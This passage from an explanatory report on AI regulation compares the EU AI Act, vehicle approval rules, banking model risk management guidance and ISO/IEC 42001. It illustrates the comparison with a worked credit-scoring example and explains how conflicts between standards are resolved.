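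This wording leaves the Commission much freedom. It has to consider the Act's requirements on, for example, data, logging and human oversight, but it could adapt them to vehicles or conclude that existing rules already cover them. Article 109 also refers only to the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, not to the duties to run a quality management system, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The Commission could therefore comply with Article 109 without adding any of these duties to vehicle law. By contrast, when the European Union moved machinery to Section B in 2026, it required the Commission to reflect these duties in machinery law by August 2028.

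Vehicles have no such deadline, because under Article 2(2) of the Act the high-risk obligations do not apply to them directly. Some summaries suggest otherwise. For example, ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for intelligent transport, gives vehicle safety components as an example of the products those obligations will cover from 2 August 2028. On that date, a carmaker will have to meet whatever AI requirements vehicle law contains by then, if any.

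The AI Act has so far had little effect on the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, as the Commission's main 2026 change to them shows. Since 2022, manufacturers could each register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type in the EU per year. The change, a regulation adopted in March 2026, lifts this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed. In return, it adds technical requirements and tests in selected parking scenarios. The Commission doesn't refer to the AI Act in the regulation's recitals or articles. However, it adopted the regulation five months before the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, so later rules will be a better test of Article 109.

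### What the UN forum adopted in 2026

In June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life cycle. They must also show that their test tools, including simulations, are credible. Once the vehicle is in use, it must record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor and report its performance. An audited management system is becoming part of vehicle law, but it covers the safety of automated driving, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate couldn't replace it.

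The rules come in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must implement the global regulation through its own procedures.

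Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month. WP.29 is planning further changes, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

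Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated driving quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the regulation technology neutral. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when carmakers replace one type of network with another, but it gives approval authorities no specific help in judging whether a training set was good enough.

The United Kingdom and Germany raised this problem in March 2025, when they proposed a working group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), they said that approval authorities and technical services have no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions, and warned that cross-sector AI rules may not suit the automotive industry. WP.29 set up the group, whose reading list, as given by GlobalAutoRegs, includes both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/PAS 8800.

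The group's April 2026 draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out the risks of AI at five stages, from specification to monitoring in use. According to the draft, existing rules may need a review to see whether they cover the testing and updating of AI. The draft was still unfinished in June, and GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) records a request to extend the work until June 2027. By late August, the group's chairs had offered to help rework the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) says had "structural shortcomings". Until the group finishes, each approval authority has to decide for itself how closely to examine the data and training behind a network like the pedestrian detector.

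## What must a bank or insurer using AI satisfy?

A bank can start using a new credit-scoring model without an assessment by a notified body or a type-approval certificate. Finance has few product safety standards. Supervisors, the public authorities that license and inspect banks and insurers, publish guidance on how firms should build, check and use their models. Most of this guidance protects soundness, meaning a firm's ability to absorb losses and pay what it owes. Consumer and anti-discrimination laws protect customers from unfair treatment.

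Much of this was in place before supervisors turned to AI. In a December 2024 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Crisanto, Prenio and colleagues found that cross-sector AI guidance mostly repeats themes from existing financial rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection. They suggest this may be why most financial authorities had not issued separate rules on AI. Banks have adopted AI without waiting for such rules. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks already use AI and the other 8% are testing or discussing it.

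### Model risk management, step by step

In April 2011, two US agencies issued guidance on "model risk management", known as SR 11-7, which influenced banks and supervisors well beyond the United States. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the same basic steps. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet sums and fixed rules, such as refusing all applicants under 18.

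Suppose a European bank receives 100,000 applications a year for personal loans of €10,000. It trains a machine-learning model on past loans to estimate each applicant's probability of default, here the chance that the applicant stops repaying within a year. It approves everyone whose estimate is low enough. The US guidance doesn't apply to this bank, but the steps it sets out describe well what supervisors in most countries expect.

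The bank first records the model in an inventory, with enough information to understand its risks. A complete inventory also shows risks that several models share. For example, if the bank's mortgage and personal loan models rely on the same faulty income data, both could fail at once.

Next, the bank ranks the model by materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. A model that decides on hundreds of millions of euros in loans belongs near the top, well above one that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch. The bank may only need to list a model near the bottom, like the branch forecast, check its performance and notice if someone starts using it for something more important.

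In most cases, the reviewers validate the model before its first use. They examine its design and the choice of data, and compare its estimates with real outcomes. They might ask why the model uses postcodes, or whether the training data includes a recession. If the bank urgently needs the model before they finish, it should consider temporary limits, such as using the model only for small loans.

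The bank then monitors the model in use. Suppose it approves 60,000 applicants with an average estimated probability of default of 2%, so it expects 1,200 defaults. A year later, 1,800 borrowers have defaulted. If the bank loses €6,000 on each default, its losses are €3.6 million higher than it forecast. The bank could recalibrate the model, rebuild it, or add a manual correction (an "overlay") to the estimates.

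All these steps depend on what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which is critical review by people who can judge the model objectively and have enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get it changed. An analyst who notices the missing recession can't provide effective challenge if the head of lending can ignore the objection. Under the 2026 guidance, the rigour of the review matters more than the structure of the department that does it, so a bank could do without a separate validation department as long as its reviewers are independent enough to be objective.

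### How a model error changes a bank's capital

With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own default estimates to calculate its minimum capital, the money from shareholders and certain investors that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For ordinary retail loans such as these, the international Basel rules give the requirement per euro lent as:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

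PD is the probability of default and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and the rules set its value based on PD. The formula estimates the losses in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse, then subtracts the losses the bank expects.

With a loss given default of 60%, raising the probability of default from 2% to 3% raises the capital requirement from about 6.2% to about 6.7% of the amount lent. On €600 million of loans, correcting the model would raise the bank's minimum capital from about €37 million to €40 million, on top of the losses it has already suffered. The supervisor can also demand a further margin or withdraw permission to use the model, whereas a certification body can only refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate.

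### Which guidance applies, and does it cover generative AI?

Four supervisors have recent guidance in this area, but its scope varies.

| Country | Guidance | Status in December 2026 | Firms | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2 | Current since April 2026 | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded |
| United Kingdom | SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Banks with permission to use their own capital models | Not excluded |
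| Canada | E-23 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Not excluded |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management | Final, with phases starting in October 2027 and October 2028 | All financial institutions | Included |

The US agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2 because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank used a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements before scoring them, SR 26-2 would cover the scoring model but not the language model, so the bank would have to choose controls for the language model through its general risk management. The agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

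SR 26-2 contains no enforceable requirements, and the agencies have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, though federal law still forbids lenders to discriminate.

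In SS1/23, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model to include methods with qualitative outputs, so a language model that summarises bank statements could fall within the definition. The regulator also expects independent validation and a named senior manager with overall responsibility. Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final E-23 in September 2025, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning.

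Of the four, only Singapore's guidelines were written specifically for AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they cover AI agents as well as generative AI. The first phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers the firm's capabilities and controls over the AI life cycle. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will consult again in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agents.

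MAS allows firms to adapt their approach to their own risks, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. For validation, this could mean more independent checks where the risk is higher. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* describes an earlier MAS paper on good practice, in which banks used either independent validation or a review by colleagues before launch, depending on how much risk the AI posed. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies also worked with MAS on a handbook with case studies, published in March 2026.

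### How the steps compare with ISO/IEC 42001

A bank with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has done some of this work, particularly on responsibilities, documents and correcting failures. The standard is a weaker match for the steps that deal with an individual model.

| Subject | Model risk management | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of the bank's models and their risks | Optional controls on documenting AI resources and systems |
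| Ranking | By materiality, including the amount of business affected | Risk assessment with criteria the organisation chooses |
| Validation | Review by people independent enough to be objective | An optional control on verification and validation, with no independence requirement |
| Monitoring | Comparison of estimates with real outcomes | Evaluation of the management system, with an optional control on monitoring AI in operation |
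| Challenge | Experts with enough standing to get a model changed | Internal audit, management review and an optional control on reporting concerns |
| Capital | Errors in approved models can raise the requirement | No equivalent |
| People outside the firm | Covered mainly by other laws | Assessment of the impact on individuals, groups and society |

The most important difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 does not require independent validation. It requires internal auditors to be objective and impartial, but they audit the management system, so the same developers could design, run and approve every test of the loan model. The US guidance also separates auditing from validation. Under it, internal audit generally checks whether model risk management works and does not repeat the validation.

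ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't prevent a bank from appointing independent validators, so there is no contradiction. A bank that already has a validation team could use it to satisfy the standard's optional control. The other direction is harder, because a bank that has met only the minimum in ISO/IEC 42001 may have to create a validation team.

### The applicants who would have repaid

ISO/IEC 42001 adds the most where the bank's own data is weakest. The bank finds out whether its 60,000 borrowers repay, but it can't observe whether the 40,000 applicants it refused would have repaid. If a model is too pessimistic about some applicants, the bank only loses business, which is much harder to detect than the defaults caused by a model that is too optimistic.

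Suppose 10,000 of the applicants arrived in the country recently and have short credit histories.

| | Recent arrivals | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Approved | 3,000 (30%) | 57,000 (63%) |
| Defaults among those approved | 45 (1.5%) | 1,755 (3.1%) |

The recent arrivals who got a loan defaulted half as often as the other borrowers. This suggests that the model may hold them to a stricter standard, but doesn't prove it, because the average default rate among all borrowers is a poor guide to the risk of applicants near the cut-off. The bank could test this by lending to 500 recent arrivals and 500 other applicants, chosen at random from those just below the cut-off, as long as consumer credit law still allowed it to lend to them. If 20 of the recent arrivals and 40 of the others defaulted, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The 60 defaults would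 cost the bank €360,000, less the interest it earned on all 1,000 loans.

SR 26-2 gives a bank little reason to pay for this experiment. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and the bank may lose only a modest profit by refusing good customers. ISO/IEC 42001 gives it a better reason, because the impact assessment has to cover effects on people outside the company, including those who never become customers. But the bank could still record the problem and accept it, if the law allows. EU law bans discrimination by ethnic origin in access to services, and refusing people because of a short credit history could have much the same effect.

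### The credit model under the AI Act

In the example, the bank's model is high-risk under the AI Act because it assesses individuals' creditworthiness. A model that detects financial fraud or scores only companies would be outside this category. The bank built the model for its own use, so it is both the provider and the deployer. From 2 December 2027, it must meet the Act's technical requirements. The bank can assess the model's compliance itself and must then register the model in an EU database.

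To check for ethnic bias, the bank may need data on ethnic origin, which data protection law tightly restricts. The 2026 amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), put the exception for bias checks in a new Article 4a. The bank may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bank corrects the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

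As a deployer, the bank must also assess the model's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment covers which people the model could affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It resembles the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, but the bank must notify the authorities of the results. Since the 2026 amendments, the bank can include or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment in this one. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses the model, and a refused applicant can ask for an explanation of the model's role in the decision.

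The three systems would therefore treat the same finding quite differently:

| Finding | Model risk management | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 1,800 defaults instead of 1,200 | Correct the model and possibly hold more capital | Take corrective action if the bank missed its own targets | Check whether the model still meets the accuracy stated in its instructions |
| The model underrates recent arrivals | Consider the lost business | Assess the effect on them and use the result in the risk assessment | Look for bias in the data and take measures against it |
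| Only the developers tested the model | Bring in independent reviewers | No objection | No objection |

### What Article 17(4) spares a bank

If a financial institution complies with the EU financial rules on internal governance that apply to it, Article 17(4) of the AI Act treats it as having fulfilled ten of the thirteen quality management items in Article 17(1). The 2026 amendments changed only paragraph 2 of Article 17, so this relief still applies.

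The three exceptions are the items most directly concerned with harm to people outside the bank:

- Point (g), the risk management system. The bank has to consider risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights as well as its own losses. It can do this within its existing risk procedures.
- Point (h), monitoring after launch. The bank would need to follow things like approval rates and complaints, since default rates reveal nothing about refused applicants.
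- Point (i), reporting serious incidents. If the bank discovered that its model had broken anti-discrimination law, it would normally have at most 15 days to report this.

Article 17(4) affects only the quality management system. The bank must still meet every technical requirement for the model itself, which matters particularly for data. EU banking law's general requirements for sound governance and internal controls are not the same as procedures for selecting and labelling training data. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the European Central Bank found only a few examples of banks that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. A bank could therefore benefit from Article 17(4) for data management even though its procedures are poorly suited to AI. It would discover this when it had to show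 that the loan model's training data met the Act's separate requirements.

Article 17(4) also requires harmonised standards to be "taken into account", and these now include the quality management standard EN 18286. The Act doesn't specify what this adds for a bank that already complies with the governance rules. The bank could reasonably use EN 18286 for the three excepted items and leave the rest of its system as it is.

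A bank that buys a scoring model and uses it under the supplier's name is only a deployer, so the Act doesn't require it to have a quality management system. It fulfils its duty to monitor the model by complying with the financial rules on internal governance. The supplier must build the complete quality management system unless it is itself a financial institution covered by Article 17(4).

### The European Banking Authority's mapping

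The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates banking rules across the EU, published its comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law on 21 November 2025. The EBA examined which existing rules already covered the same subjects as the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, concentrating on creditworthiness and credit scoring. These rules include capital law, consumer credit law, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, and the EBA's guidelines on granting loans, which contain expectations for automated scoring.

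Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and financial law. In a letter to the Commission, the EBA also described how financial law already addresses key requirements of the Act. It saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but recognised that banks might have to do some work to combine the two sets of rules.

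The result is plausible, since both sets of rules mostly require banks to have good processes, and a bank can usually extend a process to cover another kind of risk. But comparing rules by subject can exaggerate their overlap, as with the published mappings of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, a bank can have an excellent system for predicting its losses that contains nothing about applicants it wrongly refused. The mapping is also of limited use for insurers, because it covers banking and payments.

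The EBA planned further work for 2026 and 2027, mainly to develop a common understanding of the rules and help the authorities involved cooperate. Four days after the EBA published the mapping, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance. According to Bird & Bird, the EBA and the Parliament both call for proportionate implementation without unnecessary burdens.

### What Ireland asked for in 2026

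During the negotiations on the 2026 amendments, Ireland wanted the banking sector to be consulted if an August 2027 deadline proved unfeasible for banks. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a March working document with comments from 21 member states, records this request. The final law gives banks about four months more for credit scoring.

Ireland also wanted the AI Act to define "financial institution", possibly through a list of financial laws similar to the list of product laws in Annex I. The amendments added definitions of small and medium-sized companies but not of financial institutions. This leaves some doubt about who can use Article 17(4). An ordinary bank clearly qualifies, but a retailer's subsidiary that offers instalment credit may not, because it may be subject to consumer credit rules but few rules on internal governance. If it doesn't qualify, it needs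 the complete quality management system for the same kind of model a bank would use.

### What is different for insurers

For insurers, the AI Act's high-risk category covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not car insurance pricing. Article 17(4) can apply to insurers too, because the EU's main insurance law, Solvency II, has its own rules on internal governance. If an insurer uses its own model to calculate its capital, Solvency II also requires the model to be validated independently of its development.

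In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on the governance of insurance AI that the AI Act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk, such as the car insurance model. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to subjects like fairness, data, records and human oversight, and creates no new requirements. An insurer could therefore face questions about similar subjects for both its life and car insurance models, but only the life insurance model would need to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

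### Do supervisors give credit for a certificate?

No financial supervisor appears to relax its requirements for firms with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The US, British and Canadian guidance offers no such benefit. The Prudential Regulation Authority published the British guidance, SS1/23, seven months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, so SS1/23 could hardly have taken the standard into account. Article 17(4) of the AI Act refers to harmonised standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one.

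American insurance regulators come closest to accepting a cross-sector AI management standard. A December 2023 model bulletin from their national association, which many states have adopted, allows insurers to base their AI programmes on a framework from an official standards organisation. The bulletin's example is a US government framework, but ISO/IEC 42001 seems to fit the description too. However, the bulletin doesn't treat a certificate as proof of compliance, and regulators can still ask for details of a particular model and its test results.

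Some banks have nevertheless sought certification. BSI's *Axis Bank is first FS institution globally to receive AI certification* (2026) reports that the Indian bank received its certificate in January 2026, but the text below the headline says only that it was the first financial institution certified by BSI. In Indonesia, a two-stage audit of the bank BCA covered its governance policies, operational controls and risk management practices, according to SGS's *Consumer Bank Becomes First in Indonesia to Receive ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026). Both accounts come from the companies that issued the certificates.

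The audit records could still save a bank some work. A supervisor who wants to know who is responsible for the loan model, or how the bank handles complaints about it, might accept the documents the certification body examined. The bank would have to rely on its model risk team for the validation report and the comparison of 1,200 expected defaults with 1,800 actual ones.

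## Who settles a disagreement between two standards?

Nobody has general authority to settle a disagreement between ISO/IEC 42001 and a sector standard. The committees that write standards negotiate with each other, and each usually makes the final decision on its own text. After publication, each assessor applies only the rules it is responsible for. Authorities and courts can make binding decisions, but only about what the law requires. A company that uses both standards therefore has to resolve many disagreements itself.

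### Inside ISO and IEC

The rules for writing international standards are in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) combines procedures that had been partly separate. The new rules took effect on 5 October 2026, the date announced in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026).

ISO/IEC 42001 comes from SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. ISO 13485 comes from TC 210, an ISO committee on medical devices. SC 42 can't give orders to other committees that work on applications of AI, but according to JTC 1, part of its job is to give them guidance.

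Committees in related fields must keep in contact through a "liaison". One committee's representative can attend the other's meetings, speak and submit written comments, but can't vote. If the medical device committee thought a draft AI requirement would clash with ISO 14971, its representative could explain the problem, and the national standards bodies on the AI subcommittee would decide what to do. Many national bodies vote in both committees, so one that notices the clash can argue for the same solution in each.

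Two committees can also write a document together in a joint working group. This gives the sector committee more influence, because both must agree to the draft. But if a joint ISO and IEC draft fails a ballot and the committees can't agree on what to do next, each decides for itself.

ISO and IEC each have a technical management board, which decides which committee works on which subject and hears appeals. A national body has eight weeks to appeal against a decision. An appeal against a subcommittee goes first to its parent committee, then to the management board, and then to the organisation's council, whose decision is final. The national body must argue that the committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. In an appeal about a draft standard, the national body must also raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage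 the reputation of ISO or IEC.

The management boards can overrule a sector committee, but only a national body can bring an appeal, so a company would have to persuade its national body to act. Conflict with another standard is not a listed ground for appeal, although it is one for workshop agreements, a faster and less formal type of ISO document. A national body could still argue that a conflict endangers safety. Work on the draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote.

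### Horizontal documents and the common structure

ISO and IEC can give a document that matters to many committees the formal status of "horizontal document". Other committees must then take it into account when they write their own. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't gain this status merely because it applies to all industries. Both management boards have to approve the status for a document from a joint committee. The status seems better suited to a shared vocabulary such as ISO/IEC 22989, since the Directives give terminology, concepts and fundamental principles as typical contents of a horizontal document. A sector committee could still consider a horizontal document and justify a different approach.

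The rules for management-system standards are stricter. A sector-specific management standard must build on the relevant generic standard and may not alter, duplicate or contradict its requirements. A committee writing a hospital AI management standard based on ISO/IEC 42001, for example, couldn't drop the impact assessment. This rule doesn't make ISO 13485 subordinate to ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO 13485 grew out of ISO 9001. It also doesn't cover ISO 14971 or ISO 26262, which aren't management-system standards.

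All new management-system standards must also follow a common structure, with the same clause numbers, core definitions and much of the same text. In exceptional circumstances a committee may change that text to suit its subject. A coordination group can advise against the change but can't reject it. To ignore the structure altogether, a committee would presumably need permission from the management boards or the chief executives, as for any other departure from the Directives.

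Central bodies have more power before drafting begins. The proposer of a new management-system standard must submit a justification that explains how it would fit with existing ones. A joint ISO and IEC task force decides whether to approve the justification before the national bodies vote on the project.

ISO/IEC 42001 rarely contradicts a safety standard, partly because one of the rules bars management-system standards from containing product specifications, test methods or performance limits. The AI subcommittee could not, for example, have included a maximum miss rate for collapsed lungs.

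### How ISO 13485 kept its old structure

The longest-running test of these rules concerns ISO 13485 and ISO 9001. In 2003, the medical device committee revised ISO 13485 to match the ISO 9001 of the time. ISO's management board later introduced the common structure, and the September 2015 edition of ISO 9001 used it. A new edition of ISO 13485 came out five months later with the old structure. RegDesk, a company that sells regulatory software, reports that the board had given the committee permission to keep it.

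The board reopened the question in 2018. According to the committee's secretary, Wil Vargas, the board shortened the time before the next review of ISO 13485 from five years to three and asked the committee to consider adopting the common structure (Mulero, 2018, *Insights on Upcoming Revisions to ISO 13485*).

Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States objected. They run a programme in which one audit of a device maker can serve all five. In November 2018 David Boudreau, chair of the programme's council, wrote to the working group responsible for ISO 13485, in a letter quoted in *MDSAP Consortium Sparks Debate Over Upcoming Revisions to ISO 13485:2016* (Mulero, 2018). Boudreau argued that a new edition would force the programme to rewrite its audit model and retrain its auditors, just as Canada and Japan were moving to the 2016 edition. He also argued that the common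 structure contained concepts outside the regulators' authority, and that if ISO went ahead, regulators might have to exclude parts of the standard or write their own version.

This was a serious threat, because device makers use ISO 13485 largely to satisfy regulators. The review was delayed from February to April 2019. In March, the committee's chair, Peter Linders, still expected a restructured edition in 2022 with few changes of substance, according to Mulero (2019), in *CDRH Proposes New IMDRF Work Item on Standards*. But almost all the feedback opposed a revision, and ISO confirmed the existing text.

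The next review, in 2025, again left ISO 13485 unchanged. Ireland's standards body, NSAI (2025), surveyed 51 people, and 59% wanted no changes. Some respondents asked for closer alignment with ISO 9001, while others specifically opposed it. ISO's decision also avoided a problem for the FDA's new quality rule, according to McCarty's *FDA dodges QMSR bullet as ISO rejects changes to 13485* (2025). The 2016 edition will remain unchanged until April 2030, according to TÜV NORD's *ISO 13485:2016 reconfirmed* (2026).

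The board had several ways to pressure the committee, but it didn't impose the common structure. Most users supported the committee, and so, more importantly, did the regulators who gave its standard much of its value. Another sector committee might resist a cross-sector AI rule in the same way, but it would be less likely to succeed if its regulators didn't care or preferred the cross-sector rule.

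The split seems to have caused only modest practical difficulty. Swanson (2022), in *The Differences and Similarities between ISO 9001:2015 and ISO 13485:2016*, a white paper for BSI, found no significant problems and no conflicting requirements after more than six years. Swanson consults for device makers, and BSI states that the paper doesn't necessarily reflect its position. Swanson's greatest concern is the word "risk", which causes the same mismatch between these two standards as between ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 14971.

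The Johner Institute is more concerned about the mismatch and says the different structures make it difficult for device makers to merge ISO 13485 and ISO/IEC 42001 into one system. This is compatible with Swanson's finding, because two standards can be tedious to combine even if they don't contradict each other. Swanson also compared ISO 13485 with ISO 9001, the standard it is based on, and ISO 13485 has an annex that matches the clauses of the two. A device maker can use that annex for the parts that ISO/IEC 42001 shares with ISO 9001, such as internal audits and management reviews, but has to match the AI controls itself.

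A new edition of ISO 9001 could narrow the gap in the meaning of "risk", but the difference in structure would remain. TÜV NORD's *ISO Revision* (2026) expects the new edition in autumn 2026 and says it will separate risks, in the sense of hazards, from opportunities.

### How Europe divides the work

In Europe, the leaders of JTC 21 published principles for dividing work between their committee and the sectors. According to the slides *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (Hallensleben, Hilding and Bezombes, 2024), horizontal standards provide the foundations, including terminology, requirements and methods. Sector standards can refer to, include, adopt or adapt these, but should add only what is specific to the sector or technology. JTC 21 also planned to examine the AI terms and methods in existing sector standards and seek common approaches with the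 sectors as far as possible.

These principles don't cover cases where a sector's law and a horizontal standard differ. A sector standard should follow the terminology and requirements of its sector's law and also build on the horizontal standards. For medical devices, the first principle supports a definition of harm limited to injury and damage, while the second supports one that includes fundamental rights. The word "adapt" allows the medical committee some flexibility, but there is no test for when an adaptation has gone too far. JTC 21 also has no authority over the other committees, so it depends on their cooperation.

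In October 2024, *Sectors duel over required details in EU's AI standardization process* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the IT sector and industries under product safety law were clashing within JTC 21 over how detailed its standards should be. Much of the argument was about costs for smaller companies. A detailed standard saves a small company from having to work out what to test, but it may also require tests that its product doesn't need.

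Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), which includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, argues that the standards are too general. In Gornet's view, the committees keep to general statements to avoid difficult choices about values, such as what counts as fair. Precise requirements are also hard to write when the same principles apply to very different systems. The thesis proposes refocusing the standards on specific uses.

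For the X-ray tool, this could mean a standard for software that prioritises scans, with a minimum number of test images from portable machines. Compliance would be much easier to check. But Europe would need a great many such standards, and JTC 21 is already years late with standards on ten general subjects. Each new standard could also conflict with related ones, especially if it set precise limits.

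Gornet's interviews also suggest that influence in JTC 21 depends partly on money. Experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and funds to take part. A sector with many small companies could therefore lose an argument because too few of its experts attended.

### Four assessors, four decisions

After publication, the people who check compliance have to deal with any disagreement between the standards. Each has a different task and a different kind of power.

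| Assessor | What it decides | Effect of a refusal | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | Whether the management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 | No certificate, but the company can still sell its products | Appeal to the certification body, or choose another |
| Notified body | Whether a device and its maker's quality system meet EU law | The maker can't sell the device in the EU | Use the notified body's appeal procedure |
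| Vehicle approval authority | Whether a type of vehicle meets the approval rules | The maker can't sell that type | Challenge the decision in a national court |
| Bank supervisor | Whether a bank's governance and models are sound | Binding orders, or more capital | Ask for a review where one exists, then go to court |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and is meant to ensure that auditors know enough about AI. A national accreditation body can check whether a certification body meets these requirements, and the Johner Institute considers certificates from bodies without this accreditation to be of little value. But ISO/IEC 42006 does not authorize auditors to decide whether a medical device is safe.

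Under EU law, the notified body has the power to settle a disagreement between two standards. A maker can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The law doesn't, however, stop a company from approaching several certification bodies about ISO/IEC 42001.

Suppose the X-ray company tests its tool on 60 collapsed lungs imaged with portable machines, and the tool misses 12 of them, or 20%, when the company's own risk file sets a limit of 8%. The company records the failure, appoints someone to fix it and plans to retrain the model within three months. It then shows the same test report and correction plan to both assessors.

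The certification auditor could reasonably be satisfied, because the company found the problem, made someone responsible and set a deadline, so its management system seems to work. The notified body should refuse to approve the tool for portable images. With 12 misses in 60, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 11% to 32%, so even the low end is above the limit. Both assessors are right, because the auditor judged how the company responds to failures and the notified body judged the tool.

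Conversely, the company could be able to sell its medical device without a certificate for its management system. Suppose the retrained tool misses only two of 100 new portable images and passes the notified body's assessment, but the company has also included its software for screening job applicants in the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 system. If it never assessed that software's impact on people, the certification auditor would have to object.

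Nobody has to reconcile the two results. The notified body may read the ISO/IEC 42001 audit report as background, but it must reach its own conclusion. If a hospital's contract requires the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company might be legally allowed to sell the tool and still lose the customer.

Under the AI Act, the national authority that supervises a bank under financial law normally also enforces the Act for the bank's high-risk AI. The same officials can therefore compare the two sets of duties for the credit model, although they may still have to apply both. The European Central Bank remains the main supervisor of the largest euro-area banks, so two authorities would be involved in those cases.

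### What regulators and courts can decide

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it believes that a standard cited in the Official Journal doesn't fully meet the legal requirements. The European Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A company can't use this procedure directly, but it can take its evidence to a national authority.

The AI Act connects this procedure to enforcement. Suppose one country orders the X-ray company to withdraw its tool, even though the company followed a cited standard, and another country objects. The Commission then decides whether the order was justified. If it was, and the problem came from a weakness in the standard, the Commission must review the citation. That review settles whether the standard continues to bring a presumption of conformity, but the standards committee still has to rewrite the text.

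The law outranks any standard, even a cited one, because an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity. In the United States, the FDA's quality rule for device makers includes ISO 13485, but explicitly gives precedence to the underlying statute and the FDA's other regulations if a clause of the standard conflicts with them.

Courts have the final say on what the law means. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, so the court can interpret it. The case began when crushed stone beneath the floors of a building in Dublin damaged the building. The court also held that the presumption attached to the standard didn't bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone's quality was adequate under the sales contract. A cited standard therefore has more legal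 weight than a private document, but it doesn't settle every dispute about the product.

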